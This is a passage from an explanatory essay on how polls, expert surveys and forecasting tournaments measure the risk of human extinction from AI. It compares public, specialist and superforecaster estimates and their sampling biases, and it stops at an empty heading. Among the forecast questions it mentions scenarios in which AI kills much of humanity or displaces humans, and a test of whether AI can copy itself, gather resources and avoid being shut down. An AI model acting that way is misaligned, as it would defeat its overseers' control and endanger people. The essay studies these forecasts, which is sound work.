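| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
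| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Most likely causes of extinction, from a list | 16% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Most likely causes of extinction, with no list | 9% named AI |

A journalist could use these polls to claim that between 9% and 73% of the public fears extinction from AI. Much of the spread is legitimate because the questions mean different things, as they do in the surveys of researchers. Someone can be very concerned about a 1% risk without calling it likely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another poll from September 2026, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Harm can fall far short of extinction, so this result belongs in a different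 category.

Other differences are harder to explain. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults in October 2025, and Android Central reported that most of them thought AI would destroy humanity one day. Seven months later, only 27% of voters in The Argument's poll called extinction from AI likely. The populations differ slightly, and some people may think that AI could "destroy humanity" without killing everyone, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

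In the same Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. If more than half of the sample expected AI to destroy humanity, at least 11% must have held both views. The two views aren't strictly contradictory, because people could use a fairly stupid AI to start a war, but that is not the usual argument for extinction from AI.

Comparing open and closed questions measures more cleanly how many people think of AI only when someone mentions it. In Britain, 17% chose AI from a list in YouGov's 2023 polling, while 9% named it unprompted in 2024. People made fewer choices from the list (about two each, compared with three) and most other causes did worse on it, so the longer list of suggestions doesn't explain the difference. Climate change, for example, was named by 58% unprompted but chosen by 38% from the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people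 may find extinction from AI plausible only once they see it mentioned, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. Many of the answers would be non-attitudes if the first explanation is right, while the second would mean that the open question underestimates how many people think of AI.

Random choices from the list can't account for much of AI's share. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 16% of Americans chose AI and 3% chose a zombie apocalypse. People choosing at random would pick AI about as often as zombies, so they could contribute at most about 3 of AI's 16 percentage points.

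The Argument's poll raises a different doubt, about whether people act on what they say. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction from AI was likely, nearly all (25% of all voters) did not list AI. About 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for much of that difference. Some may expect extinction long after their own deaths, or doubt that politicians can prevent it. But one would also expect this result if many people had agreed with a statement they had never considered before.

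Wording matters much less when people have already made up their minds. Yahoo/YouGov also asked about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House, which was in the news at the time, and showed a random half of respondents a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it. Pollsters could run a similar experiment on extinction by adding a prominent person's opinion to half of the questionnaires. A large shift in the answers would suggest that few people had a settled view.

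### When individual errors cancel

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the best-known defence of wide samples in *The Rational Public* (1992). They accepted that many individuals' answers are unstable, but argued that random errors in opposite directions cancel out in a large sample. In about fifty years of American polls, they found that collective opinion on policy was mostly stable and that its changes were usually understandable.

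Whether this works for extinction depends on the kind of error. Suppose each answer is the sum of

- *v*, the person's considered view,
- *b*, a shift that the wording or format causes in everyone's answer, and
- *e*, a random error that differs from person to person and averages zero.

The mean of *N* answers is then the average considered view plus *b*, plus a random error of around *σ*/√*N*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of *e*. Like self-selection bias, the shift *b* does not shrink as more people answer. The gap between tasks and occupations is an error of this kind, so it appeared in all three surveys instead of averaging out.

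The argument also assumes that answers are as likely to be a given number of percentage points too high as too low. For small probabilities, people are more likely to be off by some factor than by some number of points. If everyone's considered view is 1%, but a third write 0.1%, a third 1% and a third 10%, the mean is 3.7% even though the errors are symmetrical as ratios. The median is still 1%, so Page and Shapiro's defence works better for medians than for means. It doesn't work at all for people who have no considered view *v* to recover.

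The shift caused by wording cancels out when researchers compare two results from the same question, provided that the wording affects both groups equally. YouGov asked 20,810 Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 this had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov later reported an increase from March 2025. The ten-point fall is too large to be chance, and the wording was the same, though the 46% is not a precise measure of concern.

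A real change in opinion doesn't always reflect better information. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. People answering at random wouldn't split along political lines like this. Zaller's theory that people tend to accept arguments from leaders they trust and reject them from others may explain the split, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk. If so, supporters of the same party will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and polling more of them won't cancel out those errors.

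The ranking of dangers is also fairly stable. Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids all ranked above AI on YouGov's lists in Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2025. They also ranked above AI in the open question in Britain, though climate change overtook nuclear weapons there. A wide sample can therefore show that the public considers AI a less likely cause of extinction than nuclear war, even if it can't show what probability people give to either.

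Comparing a wide sample with a narrow one is riskier, because the wording may affect them differently. If answering in percentages raises the public's estimates much more than specialists', the public will look more worried relative to specialists than it is. This may partly explain why the American public's median estimate for extinction from AI was higher than the conference authors'.

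## The case for choosing respondents by forecasting record

A narrow sample may select people for their beliefs about a risk, and a wide one may include many people who have no beliefs about it. Some researchers try to avoid both problems by choosing respondents whose past forecasts were accurate. Someone's score on questions about elections or the price of gold doesn't depend on their profession or on any interest in human extinction. People with good scores are also used to turning a rough impression into a probability, so they should be less likely to write 5% just because it sounds small.

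Most superforecasters earned the title in the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that superforecasters did better in those tournaments than subject experts and intelligence analysts. Specialists in existential risk can't show a comparable record on extinction, because nobody can check their forecasts.

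### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022 put the same questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. (The text of Hadshar's summary swaps these two numbers, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) One of the organisers describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

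1. Each participant made forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, specialists joined teams of specialists from every field, and they all revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two groups worked together, and participants revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a final time.

Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. They explained their reasoning in writing, and the organisers paid cash prizes to the people whose comments their teammates voted most useful.

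For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. A simple rule of this kind charges a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, where *p* is the reported probability. Someone who believes the true probability is *q* then expects a penalty of

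*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so honesty pays.

Rewarding accuracy cannot work for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the reward. The organisers instead rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the specialists would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to match superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-run questions as people paid to match the truth, and both groups did better than people with neither incentive. But reciprocal scoring works only if the people being matched are themselves close to the truth, which nobody can verify for extinction.

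Karger explains that the tournament's headline figures are participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward for accuracy, although Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised. In that respect the headline figures are like answers to an ordinary survey, though participants had spent much longer on the questions.

### Who took part

The organisers found specialists by writing to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and by asking professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger calls the result a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project. The specialists were younger than people might expect experts to be, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

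Organisers can use forecasting records to choose whom to invite, but the people invited still decide whether to take part. Three superforecasters told the organisers that they wouldn't take part because they didn't consider the risks serious. Those who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suggests that some of the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. If both happened, the published gap between the groups is too small. Recruiting many specialists through effective altruism would make the gap too large if that movement's members are more worried than their colleagues.

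About 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks this matters for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not much for the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their views. But the people who left could have held different views from the start, so comparing the two groups' first private forecasts would be a better check.

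### What the two groups forecast

The gap between the groups was large for AI and nuclear weapons but disappeared for natural causes. The table's specialist figures for AI and nuclear weapons come from specialists in those subjects.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
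| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

Scientists can use millions of years of evidence to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and on that question the specialists were no more pessimistic than the superforecasters. Karger takes this as a sign that specialists don't simply exaggerate every small probability. The two groups disagree where there is no such record.

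For biological risks, the superforecasters' median was 0.012%, about a thirtieth of their figure for AI. Most of that came from engineered pathogens (0.01%), with natural ones at 0.0018%. The organisers asked about biological risks in a separate questionnaire after the tournament, because their funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous information. These estimates didn't go through the four rounds of debate.

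The superforecasters distinguished between questions rather than giving low answers to all of them. They thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. They also expected AI to advance quickly. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI specialists. The groups differed far more about what such systems would do to the world. The specialists saw a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, compared with 2% to 3% for the superforecasters.

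Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. Some people may be generally more pessimistic, in which case their AI forecasts partly reflect temperament. But these participants may also have a reason to link the risks, for example if they expect AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

### Four months of argument

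The two sides moved slightly closer on AI. Before any discussion, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight on the change because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time, which may have reassured some specialists.

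Karger read the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In one exchange, a specialist relied on the estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that they were just one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also had practical complaints. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting over a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details.

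Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation in their paper on the tournament, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of events proving them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. (The next section discusses a more structured debate that followed the tournament.)

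### From short-run accuracy to the year 2100

Three researchers behind the tournament had doubts about the method before it began. The abstract of *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for it are hard to find. Most of the evidence that some people forecast reliably better than others comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, whereas the tournament asked about a date 78 years away. Studies of longer forecasts have mostly covered easier subjects with plenty of past data, such as defence spending.

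Someone can also do well on short-run questions by assuming that the world will stay much the same. That assumption is usually sound over six months, but poor if AI is about to change how the world works. In that case, people who follow the technology closely might see the change coming sooner.

The tournament has since provided a partial test, as 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

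| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the other group did. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should therefore raise their confidence in the specialists from 50% to about 79%. The four results aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios, which gives a factor of 65, would overstate the evidence. They largely reflect a single surprise, that AI models improved faster than expected.

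The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. These results suggest that specialists may expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, which would explain why they were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI and more wrong about hydrogen.

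*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute's full report, found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants in both groups were less accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The two groups' similar accuracy weakens the case for choosing respondents by forecasting record, because the superforecasters had earned their better record on short-run questions like these and still were no more accurate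 than the specialists.

Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. So far, the scores give no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%, over the other.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, had seemed to favour lower estimates of AI extinction risk. The five AI specialists who scored best gave AI extinction by 2100 a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the specialists' overall figure. The 16 superforecasters who scored best gave 0.088%. However, the superforecasters did better than the specialists only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting events, and the first real outcomes haven't shown that less worried people forecast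 better.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The problem with very small probabilities

Even a perfect record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare events. Under the penalty rule above, a forecaster who says 3% when the true probability is 0.38% expects an extra penalty of (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, the same as one who says 52.6% when the true probability is 50%. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about rare events by a factor of eight and still have an excellent score.

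Testing forecasters only on rare events would require a great many such events. If 100 independent catastrophes each had a 3% chance of happening this century, which is the specialists' figure, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened. With the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, that chance would be 68%. It would take roughly that many risks, and a century's wait, to tell which figure was closer with much confidence.

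Forecasters with good records can disagree enormously about very small probabilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight such forecasters who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was about four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%. The forecasts covered only a month, so a long time horizon can't explain the disagreement.

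Different groups of forecasters also give different medians. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put AI extinction by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure and closer to the specialists' 3%. Anyone can join Metaculus, so its users haven't all proved their accuracy. But one commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record, also gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter took this example from a list of strong forecasters that Scott Alexander had singled out, and conceded that the list was tiny and that confirmation bias might explain why they had noticed the pattern. Still, people with good forecasting records don't all share one opinion, so a researcher who surveys them has to decide which ones to invite.

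### The 2024 nuclear risk study

For its 2024 study of nuclear risk, the Institute replaced the tournament's four months of online debate with two surveys a month apart, partly because so many specialists had dropped out of the tournament. Williams and colleagues looked for experts through professional organisations, staff pages and the author lists of relevant reports. They also asked people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Participants needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 171 people who qualified, 110 completed the first survey, and all but one completed the second. The study also included 41 superforecasters.

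Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Members of the public who had taken part in the Institute's earlier studies gave 10%.

The fivefold gap between nuclear experts and superforecasters in the 2024 study is a little smaller than the closest comparison for AI. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.73%. Nuclear specialists in that tournament put the chance of nuclear weapons doing the same at 3.4%, less than twice the superforecasters' 1.8%, though only 12 nuclear specialists took part. The 2024 study surveyed far more nuclear experts, deliberately tried to include opposing views, and found a larger gap. The difference between specialists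 and superforecasters is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to AI or to the people the tournament recruited. However, the experts in the 2024 study had chosen to work on nuclear policy, and may have done so because nuclear war worried them.

The superforecasters' answers in the two studies are hard to reconcile. In 2022 they gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) by 2050, or about 0.06% a year. In 2024 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill just 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.05% a year. The second probability should be higher, because killing 10 million people is much easier. Fear of nuclear war may have eased after 2022, when Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and the two samples contained different numbers of superforecasters. Whatever the reason, the superforecasters' median isn't precise enough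 to settle a dispute over a factor of two.

Experts and non-experts don't always give different forecasts. In a 1997 survey by Philip Tetlock, 11 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat by 2047 at 29%, while 23 people without special training put it at 30%. The samples were tiny, and the non-experts were interested in current affairs but hadn't been selected for their forecasting record, so a comparison with superforecasters might have had a quite different result.

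### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI and is planned to continue until 2028. It began with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Institute recruited the experts for their professional standing, and they include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 were professors, and 30 of these worked at top-20 institutions. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so weighting their answers to match the US population doesn't make them typical Americans.

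This panel is closer to a wide sample than the tournament was, because it draws on several professions and doesn't require an interest in extinction. In its first three surveys, experts and superforecasters gave mostly similar forecasts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress.

The survey of May and June 2026, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about both large and small disasters. In its slow-progress scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in its rapid-progress scenario, AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. The estimates were 0.08% and 1% respectively by 2030, and 1% and 5% by 2050. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance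 of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event: AI killing at least 50 people or causing at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Here the superforecasters gave the highest median and the public the lowest. The table compares this result with the tournament and the nuclear study, which also sampled the public.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
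|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 (asked in 2024) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (asked in 2026) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

Each group gave the highest answer to one of the three questions. Superforecasters consider a serious AI accident or attack more likely than not, so they don't dismiss the dangers of AI, but they think it very unlikely that AI will kill everyone. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which require neither a superhuman machine nor an intention to harm humanity.

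The public's answers cover the narrowest range, from 2% to 35%, while the superforecasters' run from 0.38% to 70%. Unsure people tend to answer 50%, which would raise the public's estimates of rare events and lower its estimates of likely ones. The public could therefore look more worried than superforecasters about extinction and less worried about accidents, even if both groups had the same general attitude to AI. The three public samples were recruited in different ways, so the comparison is only rough. But adjusting the public's 35% downwards, on the assumption that the public always overstates the danger from AI, would move it further from both the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts.

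## Does the gap between samples come from knowledge or from selection?

Specialists in AI and nuclear risk usually give higher estimates of the danger than superforecasters do. People who study a danger may learn that it is larger than it looks, or people who already think it is large may be more likely to study it.

How an outsider should respond depends on which explanation is true. Suppose the outsider puts a risk at 1% and the median specialist puts it at 25%. If specialists reached 25% because of good evidence the outsider hasn't seen, the outsider should move a long way towards 25%, just as a patient can accept a diagnosis without going to medical school. If specialists already put the risk at 25% before they studied it, their agreement shows only that people with that estimate tend to become specialists.

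### What each explanation predicts

The gap between specialists and outsiders has two parts:

specialists' average − outsiders' average = (recruits' average on their first day − outsiders' average) + (recruits' change since then).

If outsiders put the risk at 4% on average, new recruits at 16%, and the same recruits at 20% five years later, then selection accounts for 12 points of the 16-point gap and study for at most 4. This calculation works only if no recruits leave in the meantime. If five of ten recruits say 10% and the other five say 30%, their average is 20%. If three of those who say 10% then quit, the average rises to about 24%, although nobody has changed their mind.

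| People to ask | If study raises estimates | If high estimates lead people to study |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers on their first day | Close to other people with the same background | Already well above them |
| The same people before and after study | Estimates rise, even among people who didn't choose to study the risk | Estimates hardly change |
| People who leave the field | Estimates stay high | Estimates are lower than those of people who stay |

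None of the surveys described so far followed recruits over time, so the evidence is indirect. A single survey that compares familiar and unfamiliar respondents, as Field's did, can't distinguish between the two explanations, because familiar respondents would be more worried under either one.

Both processes can also happen to the same people. Suppose 1,000 people who put a risk at 1% spend a month studying the arguments for it. Afterward, 100 of them find the arguments persuasive, raise their estimates to 25%, and take jobs in the field. The other 900 still say 1% and return to their previous work. Every specialist can truthfully report that studying the arguments raised their estimate, but the median estimate among all 1,000 is still 1%, so the specialists' experience is a poor guide to how the arguments affect people in general.

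People's concern may also rise after study because they have spent a year among worried colleagues, so the rise does not prove that they have learned anything true. To show that specialists' concern comes from knowledge, a researcher would need evidence that the arguments persuade people who had no prior leaning towards them, and that these people remain persuaded after hearing the opposing arguments.

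### The same questions for four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that put the same questions to four groups with different connections to AI. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

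| Group | Invited | Replies | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
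| All four groups | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

The two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle roughly as wide a range of problems as people can) supplied 42% of the replies, which raised the overall mean. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, with the same averages, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

The groups disagreed much more about the outcome than about when such machines would arrive. Their median dates for a 50% chance of arrival all fell between 2040 and 2050, but the highest estimate of catastrophe was four times the lowest. The most worried group came from the general intelligence conferences, where Müller and Bostrom say the vast majority of participants did technical work. So their labels, "theoretical" for the first two groups and "technical" for the other two, are weak evidence that hands-on knowledge of AI makes people less worried.

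Selection explains the gap better than knowledge does, although it may not be selection for fear. People at the general intelligence conferences believed that researchers should be trying to build generally intelligent systems. They gave "extremely good" outcomes 28% and catastrophe 24%, for a total of 52% on the two extremes. The most-cited authors gave them 20% and 8%, for a total of 28%. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world has reason to raise both numbers, so a conference that attracts such people will produce high estimates of catastrophe even if none of them came out of fear. The philosophers' answers are harder to explain this way, because many of them were critical of claims that AI would advance easily, and they still gave catastrophe 18%.

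Different reply rates are unlikely to have created the gap, which mostly existed before the invitations went out. If everyone from the general intelligence conferences who didn't reply had answered zero, that group's mean would fall to about 16%. For the most-cited authors to match that, the 71 who didn't reply would have had to average about 19%, more than twice the average of those who did.

Selective replies could still have made all four figures too high. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that the least speculative people may have thought the issue stupid and ignored the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The invitation to the most-cited authors also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: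 Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could guess what interested him.

### Three late replies

Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and when Müller and Bostrom compared their forecasts with the earlier ones, they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected powerful AI to arrive later.

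This comparison settles very little, partly because it covered only dates. The four groups had already shown that people can agree about dates and disagree about catastrophe, so even a perfect match on dates would not answer the main question.

The dates in the three replies weren't all reassuring either. The two most-cited authors gave an average of 2025 for a 50% chance, 25 years before their group's median. The person from the philosophy conference gave a date earlier than that group's mean of 2092 but at least 35 years later than its median of 2048. (The published differences imply either 2083 or 2103.) A few answers in the distant future had raised the mean well above the median.

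Three people are also too few. Suppose seven in ten non-respondents expected later dates than the typical respondent. A random sample of three would still include at least two who expected earlier dates about one time in five. These three weren't a random sample, because the other 25 of the 28 stayed silent even under pressure. Someone like Dreyfus, who refuses on principle, is the least likely to answer a second email. The two who expected human-level machines by about 2025 seem more like enthusiasts who had been too busy to answer the first one.

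### Eight weeks of structured argument

A more direct approach is to show each side the other's arguments and see whether people change their minds. Karger and colleagues found that neither side persuaded the other much in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but critics suspected that participants hadn't engaged properly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

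The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, and most attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

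| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone wouldn't count.

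Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one gave a reason that seems to have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

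If studying the arguments were enough to produce high estimates, 80 hours of it should have raised the sceptics' estimates more than it did. The sceptics could state the case for concern about as well as its supporters, so ignorance of it can't be the main reason they weren't worried. Ignorance of the sceptics' case can't be the main reason the other participants were worried either, since they could explain why killing everyone would be hard and why long theoretical arguments tend to fail, and they still put the risk at 20%.

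But the sceptics had already spent up to four months in the tournament, and anyone it had persuaded to go above 1% would no longer have qualified for the sceptical group. The project therefore measured how further argument affects people who had already heard some and resisted it. Also, when people are chosen for extreme answers, some of them will have been at an unusually high or low point, and their answers will drift back towards the middle without any persuasion. Even the small convergence in the medians may therefore overstate the debate's effect.

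We would also expect a sceptic who reasons well to move only a little. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, one up and the other down.

Opponents in other fields don't usually convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that fit neither category.

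### Where the two sides parted

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this were found, and worried participants would become less so if it were not. Yet learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 points to 21.5, which suggests that most of the disagreement did not depend on a single question of this kind.

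The sceptics and the worried participants agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Like Müller and Bostrom's groups, they differed mainly over what would happen next.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried participants' median |
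|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes people very unhappy within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The last row shows that much of the dispute is about timing. Over a thousand years, the sceptics were nearly as pessimistic as their opponents, although that question covers much more than extinction. The first row shows that the two sides also disagree about how likely mass death is, not only about whether a few people would survive it.

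In making these forecasts, sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and thought that a less intelligent species has poor prospects beside a more intelligent one. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. These attitudes could easily influence both a person's estimate of the risk and their choice of career, which favours selection as an explanation for the gap. However, the project didn't establish when participants had acquired them, and a few years in AI safety might well teach someone to trust theoretical arguments.

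Temperament may matter too. The online summary *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) reports that sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. With 11 people on each side, these are only hints, and the sceptics may have worked this way simply because they were used to forecasting for pay.

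For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because trusted peers would change their minds only if something surprising had happened. People might also be following their peers. If so, agreement among a hundred specialists is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the view separately.

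### An audience before and after a lecture

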